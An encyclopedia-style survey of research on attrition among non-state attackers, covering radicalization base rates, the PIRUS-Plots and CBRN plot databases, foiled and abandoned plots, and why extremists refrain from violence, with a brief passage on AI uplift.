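# Attrition Between Violent Intent and Mass-Casualty Attacks by Non-State Actors

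## The stages between wanting violence and causing mass casualties

In the study of terrorism and other mass violence, attrition is the loss of would-be attackers between wanting to do harm and carrying out an attack that kills or injures many people. Some lose their nerve. Others never find a weapon or an accomplice, botch the preparations or the attack, or confide in someone who calls the police. Attrition is high among non-state actors (individuals and groups with no government behind them), and mass violence would be far more common without it.

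Violent thoughts are common, but very few people become terrorists. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) cites research in which as many as 91% of surveyed college students reported homicidal thoughts. *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (Sageman, 2021) estimates that Western countries produce about three new jihadist terrorists per 100 million people a year. An earlier book by Sageman, as reported by The Intercept (2017), counted 66 jihadist plots in the West between 2002 and 2012, with 220 perpetrators in a population of roughly 700 million. That is about 22 people a year, or a little over three per 100 million. Because the count includes plots that were never carried out, the rate for people who hurt anyone is presumably lower.

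With a base rate this low, most attempts to spot attackers in advance fail. A test might catch every future terrorist and wrongly flag only one harmless person in a thousand. Among 100 million people, it would still flag about 100,000 harmless people along with the three terrorists. Sageman argues that in practice the people wrongly flagged are mostly open sympathisers, who never turn to violence unless state agents entrap them.

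### Radical opinion and radical action

In *The ABC Model*, McCauley (2020) acknowledges that in 2008 he put sympathisers and terrorists on one scale, treating the terrorist as a sympathiser who had gone further. He drew a single pyramid with sympathy near the base and terrorist attacks at the top. He and his colleagues have since used two pyramids.

The opinion pyramid starts at its base with people who are neutral about a cause. Above them are sympathisers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence for it, then people who justify violence, and at the top people who feel a personal moral obligation to use it. The action pyramid starts with the inert, who do nothing. Above them are activists, who stay within the law, then radicals, who break it, and at the top terrorists, who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either direction, and a person's place in one pyramid is a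 weak guide to their place in the other. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) keeps the same separation between opinion and action.

Interviews with former extremists support it. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic, 2025) describes a study of 129 former radicals and extremists from twelve countries, 30 of whom had committed violence. Of those 30, 87% had supported violence, as had 76% of the people who never used it. The paper also reports a fair criticism of the pyramids, that they lack exact boundaries between levels and an explanation of what moves a person from one to another.

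Several researchers have estimated how many people who approve of violence act on it. In July 2005, just after the London Underground bombings, the polling firm ICM asked 500 British Muslims whether further suicide attacks in the UK would be justified, and 5% said yes. *Containing the Narrative* (Leuprecht, Hataley and colleagues, 2010) scaled this up to about 50,000 adults, compared it with the several hundred terrorism-related arrests since 9/11, and concluded that about 200 of the 50,000 had acted. *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* (2014), by McCauley and Moskalenko, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, used the same poll and the same description of the arrests but concluded that one in a hundred had acted. This is the source of their often-repeated statement that 99% of people with radical ideas never act.

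American figures are lower. In RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), Brian Michael Jenkins drew on polls suggesting that some 60,000 American men looked favourably on violent jihadists, and counted 25 homegrown jihadists who had carried out attacks in the US in nearly sixteen years. Bastiaens and colleagues cite research which found that 8% of American Muslims thought violence in defence of Islam was sometimes justified and 0.01% engaged in terrorist activity.

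| Source | Radical opinion | Action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCauley and Moskalenko, UK | about 50,000 adults | several hundred arrests | 1 in 100 |
| Leuprecht and colleagues, UK | about 50,000 adults | about 200 people | 1 in 250 |
| Bastiaens and colleagues, US | 8% of Muslims | 0.01% of Muslims | 1 in 800 |
| RAND, US | about 60,000 men | 25 attackers | 1 in 2,400 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what each author counts as acting. A terrorism-related arrest may concern money or propaganda, whereas Jenkins counted only people who carried out attacks. Estimates of how many people hold radical opinions are also uncertain. Five per cent of 500 respondents is 25 people, and sampling error alone would put the British figure anywhere from about 30,000 to 70,000. The poll also measured opinion at one time, while the arrests accumulated over years in which people adopted and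 abandoned radical opinions. One in a hundred is therefore probably too high for actual attacks. *Non-Involvement in Terrorist Violence* (Schuurman, 2020) looks beyond jihadists to the IRA and the German neo-Nazis of the National Socialist Underground, and states that for every person who committed terrorist violence there were hundreds "if not thousands" of like-minded others who did not.

None of these ratios starts with a count of people who intended violence. McCauley and Moskalenko found no poll that asked Muslims whether they felt a personal duty to fight, and guessed that fewer than 5% would say yes. Most of the 99% may have done nothing because they never intended to act, rather than because something stopped them.

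### From approval to attack

A finished mass-casualty attack usually has these stages behind it:

1. Approval. The person thinks violence justified, for a cause or against people he hates.
2. Personal intent. He means to do it himself.
3. A plan, with a target, a method and some idea of when.
4. Means: the weapon, and whatever money, skill, access or help its use demands.
5. An attempt to use the weapon on people.
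6. Mass casualties.

An attrition filter is anything that makes some would-be attackers drop out or fail between intent and mass casualties. Its pass rate is the share of people reaching it who get through. Pass rates multiply, so five filters that each let through one person in four together let through about one in a thousand.

The order is that of a plot, and a life may not follow it. The man who drove a truck into the Bastille Day crowd in Nice in 2016, killing 86 people, had been planning for up to a year, yet signs of religious radicalisation appeared only about two weeks before the attack, according to Bastiaens and colleagues. Others join a violent group for revenge, for excitement or because a friend is in it, and pick up the opinions later. Approval, in other words, is a stage that people can skip. Preparation is much harder to skip. In six British plots from 2004 to 2007 that Bastiaens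 and colleagues discuss, everyone involved showed behaviour such as seeking training or acquiring weapons, and at most half showed signs of extremist belief. (Researchers chose those cases because they were plots, so some preparation was bound to turn up. The weak showing of belief is the more telling result.)

The case of Humam al-Balawi concerns mobilisation, the move from intent to preparatory steps. Al-Balawi was a physician in Jordan who wrote in praise of jihad online. By late 2008 he was telling his wife that he wanted to go and fight. According to McCauley and Moskalenko, for at least four months after that he kept posting and seeing patients but took no steps to go. Then Jordanian intelligence questioned him, recruited him as an agent and sent him to Pakistan. Militants there gave him a bomb that he could not have made himself, and in December 2009 he used it to kill seven CIA agents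 and a Jordanian officer at a base in Khost, Afghanistan. His father said that he would have stayed behind his computer forever if he had been left alone.

Al-Balawi's wife disagreed, believing that he had decided on an attack while still in Jordan and had tricked two intelligence services into paying for the journey. McCauley and Moskalenko answer that he knew nobody in Pakistan and had no idea what he could attack or how, so he can hardly have had a plan. Their reading is the better one on the evidence they give, though that evidence concerns one man and relies on relatives' memories. Al-Balawi had also written that he would be ashamed to refuse the bomb once someone offered it. McCauley later took this to suggest that having the means for an attack can strengthen the motive.

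### Abandoned, foiled and failed

A plot can stop short in three ways. It is abandoned if the plotters drop it before they try to use a weapon, and foiled if the authorities stop it before that point. In a failed attack, someone tries to use a weapon, but the weapon or the person using it does not perform as intended.

In an invented example, two brothers and a friend decide to shoot people at a town's summer fair, choose the day and get guns. They abandon the plot if the younger brother says he cannot go through with it and the other two let the matter drop. The police foil it if the friend boasts to his sister (researchers call such disclosure leakage), she tells the police, and officers arrest all three the night before. The attack fails if the three reach the fair but their guns jam and the crowd gets away.

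The labels record how a plot ended, which may not reflect why it ended. If the brothers give up because a patrol car keeps passing the house, the plot counts as abandoned even though the police were a large part of the reason. An arrest also makes it impossible to know what would have happened next. Jenkins wrote for RAND that American authorities had thwarted more than three-quarters of the plots since 9/11, but he added that not all of these would have become attacks. If the police in the invented case had waited another week, the younger brother might have backed out on his own. A count of foiled plots therefore includes an unknown number that would have collapsed anyway.

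Abandoned plots also leave the fewest traces. Clayton Waagner, an American who believed that God had told him to fight abortion, escaped from prison in 2001 and tracked several abortion doctors. McCauley and Moskalenko report that he had an easy shot but could not bring himself to pull the trigger, and turned to hoax letters instead. The account of his not shooting comes from his own book. Most people who give up at that point do not write books about it, and Schuurman notes that little public information exists on extremists who never became violent.

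### How many casualties count as "mass"

If the guns work and the three men wound two people at the fair, the plot has ended in an attack, but few would call it a mass-casualty attack. There is no single threshold for that term. The main US dataset uses four people, while people debating AI often have thousands in mind.

The choice of death threshold affects what researchers can measure. The 20 jihadist attacks in the US between 9/11 and mid-2017 killed an average of about five people each, by Jenkins's count for RAND. Cato Institute's *A Minuscule Possibility* reports that foreign-born terrorists murdered 3,046 people on American soil from 1975 to 2023. About 98% of those victims died on 9/11, which was 213 times as deadly as the next worst attack. A threshold of four deaths leaves researchers a set of cases to compare, but a threshold of a thousand leaves only 9/11, and nobody can estimate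 a pass rate from one event.

The filters also differ between a shooting that wounds four people and an epidemic that kills thousands. Driving into a crowd takes little preparation or skill, as Jenkins points out, and vehicles, knives and (in the US) firearms are easy to get, so the means stage stops few people from carrying out attacks of that size. Yet such attacks are rare, so something else must stop most people who approve of them. A deliberate epidemic would require far more materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily pass on in writing. It would also take time, during which the plotters could change their minds, quarrel or attract an informer. The rarity of stabbings and truck attacks is good evidence that few people are willing to commit them, but it is much weaker evidence about the few who might want an epidemic, because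 lack of skill could be what stops them.

AI policy has to deal with this uncertainty. The fear is that AI will spread dangerous capability through uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task with AI's help, compared with the other tools they have. The number of additional attacks would depend on how many willing people are held back only by lack of capability. Suppose a hundred people intend a very large attack and ninety of them lack the skill. If eighty-five of the ninety would have given up or been arrested anyway, removing the skill barrier adds five attackers. If only ten would have, it adds eighty. We cannot tell from polls and arrest counts which case is closer to the truth, because they do not identify the people who had the intent and stopped only because they lacked the skill. The number of willing people may not be fixed either. Al-Balawi, for example,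 talked for months and acted only after other people gave him the means.

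## Where recorded plots end

Databases of plots, unlike opinion polls, start with people who had already taken a practical step towards an attack, so researchers can see what became of them. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) introduced PIRUS-Plots, a database of American plots from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland.

PIRUS-Plots contains 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes from 1990 to 2021. Jensen and colleagues built it by looking for plots in each person's record in an older START database of people who had radicalised in the US. They accepted a plot if it was premeditated, had a target in the US and involved someone the authorities had arrested, charged or convicted over it. The plotters also had to have taken at least one step, such as trying to get a weapon or watching a target. The dataset therefore excludes people who only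 made threats and violence that broke out spontaneously at demonstrations. It also excludes attacks by foreigners, including 9/11.

Excluding 232 financial crimes, such as sending money to a terrorist organisation, leaves 1,201 plots. The researchers classed 243 as property crimes, 284 as plots to harm fewer than four people and 674 as mass-casualty plots, meaning plots to kill or injure four or more. They automatically counted any attack that hurt at least four people as mass-casualty. For other plots, they inferred intent from the plotters' statements and choice of weapon and target, so some of the 674 may not have been intended to harm that many people.

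Jensen and colleagues measure success in two ways. By the looser measure, a plot succeeds if someone uses a weapon against a target, even if nobody is hurt. By the stricter measure, the attacker must also achieve his immediate aim, which in a mass-casualty plot means killing or injuring at least four people.

| Outcome | Property crimes | Low-casualty plots | Mass-casualty plots |
|---|---|---|---|
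| Foiled | 14.4% | 41.4% | 63.8% |
| Failed | 9.1% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Weapon used | 76.5% | 51.6% | 27.9% |
| Weapon used and aim achieved | 76.1% | 46.1% | 9.1% |

In round numbers, the authorities foiled 430 of the 674 mass-casualty plots, and another 56 failed. Someone used a weapon in the remaining 188, and 61 of those attacks killed or injured four or more people. Arrests ended by far the most plots, but the drop from 188 attacks to 61 is also large. In low-casualty plots, by contrast, nearly nine in ten of the attacks in which someone used a weapon achieved their aim. Hurting many people seems to be much harder than hurting a few, even for attackers whom nobody stops beforehand. Part of the gap may come from the coding, if some of the 188 attackers were not trying to hurt four or more people.

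The violent attacks in the database killed 573 people and injured 2,821 over 32 years. The average successful attack killed 1.7 people.

### What separates the plots that get through

Jensen and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a violent plot related to its outcome, holding the other features constant. They counted each person in each plot separately, which gave 1,532 person-plot pairs, so a plot with five known members could count five times. Their main finding, that 70% of plots fail, comes from this sample and counts foiled plots as failures. They report the regression results as odds ratios. A ratio of 3 means the odds of success were three times as high when the feature was present, and a ratio below 1 means the odds were lower.

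| Feature | Odds ratio, weapon used | Odds ratio, aim achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Plotter acquired a weapon | 9.93 | 3.49 |
| Soft target | 3.00 | 5.17 |
| Each extra tie to another extremist | 1.26 | no clear effect |
| Plotter expressed a threat | 0.21 | no clear effect |
| Plotter tried to recruit others | 0.18 | no clear effect |
| Bombing or assassination | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mass-casualty rather than low-casualty plot | 0.31 | 0.09 |
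| Informant knew of the plot | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Bystander tipped off the police | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Jensen and colleagues found that the odds of success were nearly ten times as high for plotters who acquired a weapon. They describe these plotters as nearly ten times more likely to succeed, but a tenfold increase in odds is usually a smaller increase in probability. For example, a plot with a 10% chance of reaching an attack has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 10 to 9, which is a chance of about 53%, or roughly five times the original. The weapon estimate is also imprecise. Given its standard error, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to about 40. Some effect is unsurprising, since plotters cannot use weapons they do not have.

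Attackers who chose soft targets did better by both measures, and their advantage was larger when success meant achieving their aim. Soft targets are places and people with little protection, such as shops, schools, places of worship and private citizens. Jensen and colleagues also include police officers because they are easy to find, even though they are armed.

Ties to other extremists raised the odds of an attack, while attempts to recruit lowered them sharply. A plausible explanation is that plotters who already know other extremists can draw on their help, while those who go looking for help have to tell strangers what they are planning. Expressing a threat also lowered the odds, presumably because it too gives away the plotter's intentions. Nearly half of all the crimes in the database involved an expressed or implied threat beforehand.

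The ratios for informants and tips mostly reflect the fact that the police can stop a plot they know about. More interestingly, neither the size of the local police force nor the distance to the nearest FBI office made a measurable difference. Plots were usually discovered because somebody talked. Members of the community alerted the authorities to a third of the foiled mass-casualty plots, informants or undercover agents to a quarter, and relatives or friends to nearly a tenth. Police surveillance uncovered about 2%.

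Jensen and colleagues also studied the earlier stage of mobilisation, comparing people who had plotted violence with 132 others who had faced charges for threats but had picked no specific target and taken no real step towards an attack. Members of a clique, a small circle cut off from larger extremist groups, had 5.5 times the odds of mobilising to violence. Each further tie to another extremist raised the odds by 31%, and each year of age lowered them by 3%. Among those who mobilised, lone offenders had 2.4 times the odds of planning a mass-casualty crime rather than a low-casualty one. Clique members and people with military experience each had 1.9 times the odds.

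Friends may well push each other towards violence, as these figures suggest, but the estimate for cliques could be too high. The comparison group consists of people whose threats were serious or public enough to bring charges, so a quiet clique that talked about violence for a year and then drifted apart would appear in neither group.

### From bombs to guns

Explosives featured in nearly half of American plots from 2001 to 2010 and 31.5% of those from 2011 to 2021, while the share involving firearms nearly doubled to more than half. Jensen and colleagues attribute the change to differences in how the weapons are obtained and prepared. A bomb requires planning, materials, assembly and storage, and someone may notice at any of these stages. Many Americans already own a gun, and buying one legally arouses little suspicion. Preparation has also become shorter. In the latest decade, 90% of plots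 went from choosing a target to an attack or arrest in under a year. Lone actors, who plan and carry out violence without accomplices or direction from a group, accounted for 37.7% of the crimes from 1990 to 2000 and 71% of those from 2011 to 2021.

Although plotters turned to simpler weapons, the share of plots that achieved their aim barely changed, from 25.1% in 2001 to 2010 to 25.4% in 2011 to 2021. Failures fell from 16.2% to 5.8%, as expected when plotters switch from homemade bombs to factory-made guns, but the share that the authorities foiled rose from 42.3% to 55.7%. Informants were present in 23.4% of cases in the earlier period and nearly 40% in the later one. Social media also gave plotters a place to issue threats in front of strangers, who are more willing than friends or relatives to report them.

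These figures include property crimes, and the mix of plots changed between the decades, so they do not prove that better policing offset the easier weapons. The success rate was 48.4% in the 1990s, and Jensen and colleagues attribute the fall since then partly to the decline of property crime, which usually succeeds. The figures still give a reason to doubt that the filters are independent. Plots that once failed for technical reasons may now last long enough for an informant to hear of them.

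### The count for 2024 and 2025

START also runs a newer database, Terrorism and Targeted Violence in the United States. According to START's *August News*, it contains 235 terrorist plots for 2024 and 332 for 2025. Deaths rose from 10 to 42, injuries from 93 to 205, and plots against government personnel and facilities from 50 to 125. At least 290 of the 332 plots in 2025 killed nobody, because 42 deaths could have come from at most 42 plots. PIRUS-Plots averages about 45 crimes a year, so the newer figures cannot be treated as a continuation of that series. Much of the difference probably comes from how START collects cases.

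The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that monitors extremism, counted far fewer incidents. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) reports 74 for 2025, up from 58 in 2024. ISD counts a plot only if it involved overt preparation, and excludes property crime, personal quarrels and attacks that it attributes entirely to mental illness. The 74 incidents killed 50 people, more than START recorded for 332 plots, so the two organisations evidently disagree about which killings to count. Zoschak and Keneally note that ISD improved its system for finding incidents in January 2025, which may account for some of the increase from 2024.

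In 39 of the 74 incidents (53%), the attacker used a weapon or tried to, compared with 36% for mass-casualty plots in PIRUS-Plots. The difference may mean very little. ISD left out an estimated 100 to 500 school threats from the same year that might have qualified as plots, because its analysts did not know enough about the motives. Counting 100 of them as disrupted plots would lower the share of attacks to 22%, and counting 500 would lower it to 7%.

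### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots

START keeps a separate worldwide database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) plots by non-state actors, which grew out of an earlier database called POICN. An early START analysis of POICN covered 458 events from 1990 to 2011, and *Pick Your POICN* later presented 517 events up to 2017. According to NDU Press (2018), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, many of the 517 were probably attempts to carry out attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

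Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports that the current version has 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Formal groups were behind 64.4% of them and individuals behind 14.2%, whereas the American perpetrators of recent years mostly acted alone. In 284 of the events, someone used a CBRN weapon or tried to, and at least 122 of those attacks took place amid insurgencies. Binder lists 65 attacks in which the agent or material is known to have killed someone. (He gives this as 31.3% of attacks, but 65 out of 284 is 22.9%.) For 28 attacks, the number of deaths is unclear from public sources. Known deaths over the whole period total 546, and at least 5,845 people were injured.

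Only 28 of the 284 attacks and attempts were biological, against about 237 that were chemical. Far more people pursue chemical weapons, but that explains only part of the difference. About half of the roughly 456 events with a chemical agent reached an attempt, compared with about a fifth of the roughly 132 with a biological agent. In 51 events plotters explored both kinds, and any who settled on a chemical weapon still count in the biological total. Even without those 51 events, the share of biological events that reached an attempt is no more than about a third. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has involved a toxin, which is a poison from a living organism and cannot spread from person to person.

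Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned. In at least 12, they went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2017, a Sydney cell that took orders from the Islamic State planned a chemical attack and dropped it. The cell then tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and went back to a chemical plot, which the authorities stopped. Binder suspects, but cannot show, that many people who carried out conventional attacks had earlier considered CBRN weapons and given up on them.

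If so, a filter that stops a CBRN plot may only divert the plotter to conventional weapons. Binder points out that a conventional plot may be more likely to succeed, so a government could conceivably decide that it is better not to push plotters away from CBRN weapons.

The 593 events also exclude most crimes without a political motive. Binder's team has started a separate database for those. Its 71 events, mainly from 2014 to 2023, caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Some of the perpetrators wanted to hurt an employer or a business rival and cared little who else suffered. Estimates of the danger based only on terrorist plots omit these crimes.

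*Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process* (Clark and Guarrieri 2020) uses the 517 POICN events to simulate where CBRN plots stop. Each simulated adversary starts with a plot and a choice of agent, and may then acquire the agent, turn it into a weapon and try to use it. At each stage the adversary can move on, stay there, give up or be caught by the police. Clark and Guarrieri derive the probabilities of these outcomes from the real events, then run the simulation many times and count where the adversaries end up.

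Few real events exist for some kinds of perpetrator, so the model uses weighting. When the simulated adversary is a cult, each of the 43 cult events counts for more than each of the other 474, but the others still contribute. This makes the estimates steadier but also makes different perpetrators look more alike than they are. Clark and Guarrieri acknowledge that other researchers might choose other weights. They found that perpetrator type, weapon type and outcome were correlated, and caution against applying the results to people who never pursued CBRN weapons.

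Clark and Guarrieri counted a plot as abandoned if the plotters tried to produce a usable weapon and could not, reasoning that these plotters had no choice but to stop. Their simulation therefore groups people who lacked the ability to carry out an attack with people who changed their minds. This matters a great deal for studying the role of skill, because better instructions might change the outcome for the first group but would not affect the second.

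### Abandonment, arrest and stings

PIRUS-Plots has no separate outcome for abandoned plots. Foiled plots, failed plots and plots in which someone used a weapon add up to 100%. Jensen and colleagues count a decision to abandon the attack as failure in one place, but elsewhere they reserve failure for people who tried to use a weapon. On either definition, abandonment accounts for at most 8.3% of mass-casualty plots. The true figure is surely higher, because people who quietly drop a plot rarely face the arrest or charges that would put them in the database.

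The CBRN figures appear to have the same gap. The motive is unknown in 60 of the 593 events, and 45 of those 60 were attacks, presumably because plots that unknown people gave up seldom came to light. All 22 events that START links to opponents of abortion were attacks, but other such plots probably collapsed or ended in arrest without being recorded. A single disclosure can also account for most of a country's recorded events. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by one group, and the database contains only two other Chinese events for the whole period.

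Most of the plots missing from the records never led to an attack, so recorded pass rates are too high. The records also overstate the importance of arrest relative to people changing their minds.

Statisticians would call a foiled plot a censored observation, like a patient who leaves a survival study early and whose later survival is unknown. Without any police action, the share of mass-casualty plots in PIRUS-Plots that led to the use of a weapon would have been between 28%, if every foiled plot would have collapsed anyway, and 92%, if every one would have gone ahead.

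The usual way to narrow such a range, assuming that the censored cases would have turned out like the rest, works poorly here. It would mean that about three-quarters of the foiled mass-casualty plots would have ended with someone using a weapon, as the unfoiled ones did. But most of the plots that people dropped in silence never got into the database, so the unfoiled plots in it are mainly those that reached an attempt. The police also do not stop plots at random. They hear about plotters who talk, and people who talk may be less careful or less serious than those who keep quiet. But officers may also wait until an attack looks close, in which case the people they arrest would be unusually far along. These two biases run in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

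Stings make foiled plots even harder to interpret. In a sting, an informant or undercover officer typically poses as a sympathiser, an accomplice or a supplier. Informants and undercover agents helped to foil 316 of the plots in PIRUS-Plots, about half of those the authorities foiled. Jihadists were behind 41.8% of the 316, which Jensen and colleagues see as some support for critics who accuse the authorities of unfairly targeting religious and ethnic minorities. A scheme counts as a plot after a single practical step, such as trying to get a weapon, and a suspect may take that step because an informant has offered him a weapon. Some suspects would have found another supplier, but others might have gone on talking indefinitely, as al-Balawi's father thought his son would have done. If a sting draws in someone who would only have talked, the database records a foiled plot even though the police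 prevented no attack.

This problem affects CBRN plots less. START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction* summarises a 2024 conference talk in which Binder noted that informants, undercover agents and stings had revealed relatively few of them, while a high proportion had been discovered through chance encounters with the police. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* attributes many successful interdictions to searches on probable cause and to surveillance, and lists the reasons for others as unknown. Binder thinks that public accounts understate the role of surveillance, because electronic monitoring may have prompted many of the searches. But if luck uncovered a large share of the plots, the police have presumably missed others, including some that failed before any outsider knew of them.

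## Why people hold back or give up

Most extremists never plot an attack, and databases of plots alone cannot explain why. *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) compared 206 extremists from 13 Western countries. Half had helped to plan, prepare or carry out a terrorist attack. The other half never had, although they too accepted such attacks in principle.

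### Extremists who never start

The sample contains equal numbers of jihadists and right-wing extremists, active roughly between 1980 and 2020. Many in the non-violent half had still committed crimes. Some had attacked members of minorities on impulse or vandalised property, and others had been convicted of recruiting, fundraising or spreading propaganda. Schuurman and Carthy chose people who had since left extremism, so that nobody would count as non-violent merely because police had arrested them before they could attack. They coded each person's life on 159 items, using interviews, memoirs, Dutch police files, court records and press reports.

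Five features stood out in their regression. The odds ratios are for involvement in terrorist violence.

| Feature | Violent half | Non-violent half | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group or movement relied on violence alone | 77 of 99 | 17 of 102 | 14.06 |
| Access to weapons | 83 of 103 | 38 of 99 | 10.01 |
| Self-control (six-point scale) | average 2.7 | average 3.9 | 0.49 per point |
| Had joined an extremist group | 58 of 103 | 86 of 103 | 0.21 |
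| Was raising children | 15 of 103 | 35 of 102 | 0.20 |

The result for weapons follows partly from the definitions, because Schuurman and Carthy count obtaining weapons as preparing an attack and place anyone who prepared an attack in the violent half. Some of the 83 will have got a gun because they had already decided to use it, but others may have had one before they decided. Schuurman and Carthy cite research in which owning weapons made people more confident that they could succeed, which fits McCauley's suggestion that having the means can strengthen the motive.

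Even taken at face value, a tenfold increase in odds leaves most armed extremists non-violent. Schuurman and Carthy chose a sample in which about half had turned to terrorism, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of all extremists who do. But if one in a hundred extremists without weapons turned to terrorism, ten times the odds would mean that about nine in a hundred of those with weapons did, and the other 91 held back.

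The gap in self-control may partly reflect differences in the sources. Schuurman and Carthy had only secondary sources, such as press reports, for 85 people in the violent half, compared with 32 in the other half. A former extremist telling his own story is likely to seem more self-controlled than an attacker described by prosecutors and journalists.

The evidence that having children restrains people is weaker, although the idea is plausible because parents have more to lose and less time. Only 50 people in the sample were raising children, and someone who plans to die in an attack may avoid starting a family. Schuurman and Carthy also tested 118 features for a link with violence, so about six should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. In the regression, children and group membership pass only that threshold, while strategy and weapons also pass a much stricter one meant to deal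 with this problem.

Interviews with former American white supremacists also suggest that having children can hold people back. In *Recruitment and Radicalization among US Far-Right Terrorists*, Simi, Windisch and Sporer (2016) looked for the barriers that had kept their interviewees from mass-casualty violence. None had committed it, though some had come close and most had used other violence for the cause. One barrier was lack of time. Children, partners and jobs took up hours that could have gone to planning an attack, as did drinking, taking drugs and fighting rival gangs.

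Low self-control may therefore make people more likely to turn to violence but less able to carry out a complex attack. It is associated with terrorist violence in Schuurman and Carthy's sample, which includes both simple and elaborate attacks, but a heavy drinker who is always in fights is badly suited to months of preparation. Al-Qaeda's leaders seem to have understood this. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, one senior member told interrogators that patience was the second most important quality they looked for in the hijackers, after willingness to die.

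### Groups that restrain their members

The most surprising result in the table is that 83% of the non-violent extremists had joined an extremist group, compared with 56% of the violent ones. This needs explaining, because extremist groups such as al-Qaeda and the IRA carried out violent attacks.

Schuurman and Carthy explain this by the strategy of the group or movement. Some, such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, hold that only violence works, and their followers had 14 times the odds of involvement in an attack. Others are also willing to use elections, recruitment or propaganda. Of the 107 people in the sample whose group or movement did not rely on violence alone, 85 were in the non-violent half.

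A group of this second sort has good reason to restrain its members, because the state can imprison or kill them all and a bombing by one member may lead the police to pursue everyone. Schuurman and Carthy argue that such groups teach people to stay just inside the law while still hoping for revolution. The groups that their non-violent subjects joined had existed for 77 months on average, compared with 30 for those that their violent subjects joined, perhaps because groups that attack do not last long. West Germany's Red Army Faction could live underground for years in the twentieth century on bank robberies and help from sympathisers, but Schuurman and Carthy think this very unlikely under modern surveillance. American right-wing extremists began to promote "leaderless resistance" in the 1990s because the authorities kept breaking up their cells, and jihadist groups later also urged followers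 to attack on their own.

Individual members also want to stay alive and free. The project summary *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence?*, published on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, adds that many extremists are unwilling to take personal risks for their cause, despite their reputation for fanaticism. Schuurman had earlier compared this to free-riding, where an extremist who wants a revolution can leave the killing and the risk of prison to others.

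Even people who organise suicide attacks may be unwilling to carry one out. The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari and colleagues interviewed 14 organisers for *Making Palestinian "Martyrdom Operations"/"Suicide Attacks"* (2009). Merari later said that nine of them had admitted they would not be willing to do it themselves. They avoided the word "afraid" and said it took a special kind of person. The other five said they would do it in principle but were more important as commanders.

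Legal politics gives extremists an outlet other than violence. In Schuurman and Carthy's sample, 65% of the non-violent extremists took part in non-violent activism after they radicalised, compared with 25% of the violent ones. The non-violent extremists were also more likely to have had a political party that represented some of their views. Feeling unrepresented may also matter earlier, when people radicalise. A follow-up by Schuurman and Carthy, *Citizens, Extremists, Terrorists* (2025), found that this feeling was more common among radicalised people than in the general population. A government might therefore prevent some attacks by tolerating an extremist party. Schuurman and Carthy warn that such a party can also seriously damage a democracy from within, as they think Golden Dawn did in Greece.

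Several other studies have found that group membership makes extremists more likely to use violence. Schuurman and Carthy suggest that their result differs because those studies did not separate groups by strategy and counted hate crimes and other violence along with terrorist attacks. Strategy cannot fully explain the difference, because group members are more common in the non-violent half of the sample even before any adjustment. The choice of subjects may have contributed. Schuurman and Carthy found their non-violent extremists through memoirs, exit programmes and trials for offences such as fundraising, all of which favour people who had belonged to a group. Someone who read neo-Nazi websites alone and then lost interest would be very hard to find. The protective effect of joining a group is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

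The result is easier to reconcile with Jensen and colleagues' finding that members of cliques had much higher odds of moving towards violence. Such cliques are cut off from larger groups, so they have no leaders with an organisation to protect. Established groups may also turn away people who seem erratic or unreliable, which would make such people more common among those who act alone.

In their comparison, Schuurman and Carthy counted anyone who had joined in planning an attack as violent, even if that person later pulled out, so their results concern why people start. The evidence on why people stop comes mostly from interviews and individual cases.

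### Fear and revulsion close to the act

Merari and his colleagues interviewed 15 Palestinian would-be suicide bombers, and he reported in a news story, *New study delves inside suicide bombers* (2010), that 66% of them admitted to having been afraid and having hesitated. He had earlier told CBS News, in about 2001, that a total absence of fear was the only abnormal thing about suicide bombers. He based that view on a study of every suicide bombing in the Middle East since 1983.

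Both observations could be right. The bombers in his earlier research had carried out their attacks and died, and they may have been calmer than those who survived to give interviews. But the dead may have been just as frightened, and nobody could ask them.

Fear does not always stop an attack. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Zealotry, nationalism drive bombers* describes a would-be bomber named Moqadi, by then in an Israeli jail, who had doubts before pressing the button. Experts told the newspaper that a bomber's commitment to a group often carries him past such doubts, because he cannot back out without losing face. An organiser who keeps a recruit among people who expect him to die is using the recruit's fear of shame to counter his fear of death. The seven imprisoned Palestinians studied in *Ordinary People and Death Work* (2006) included some who had changed their minds and others whose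 attacks had failed or whom the authorities had stopped, but seven people are too few to show how often fear stops an attack.

Revulsion at killing is a separate obstacle. The clearest case so far is Clayton Waagner, the anti-abortion fugitive who had an easy shot at a doctor but could not take it. Simi and colleagues describe something similar among white supremacists. Many had been in ideologically motivated fights, but some could not justify killing large numbers of people they did not know. *Why Radicalization Fails* (2018), a journal article by Simi and Windisch from the same research, lists a preference for violence between individuals as a barrier in its own right. Some extremists also condemned attacks on people they saw as defenceless.

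The interviews cannot show how strong this barrier is. Everyone in the sample had stopped short of mass-casualty violence, so there is nobody to compare them with. Some people who carried out massacres may have had the same scruples and overcome them.

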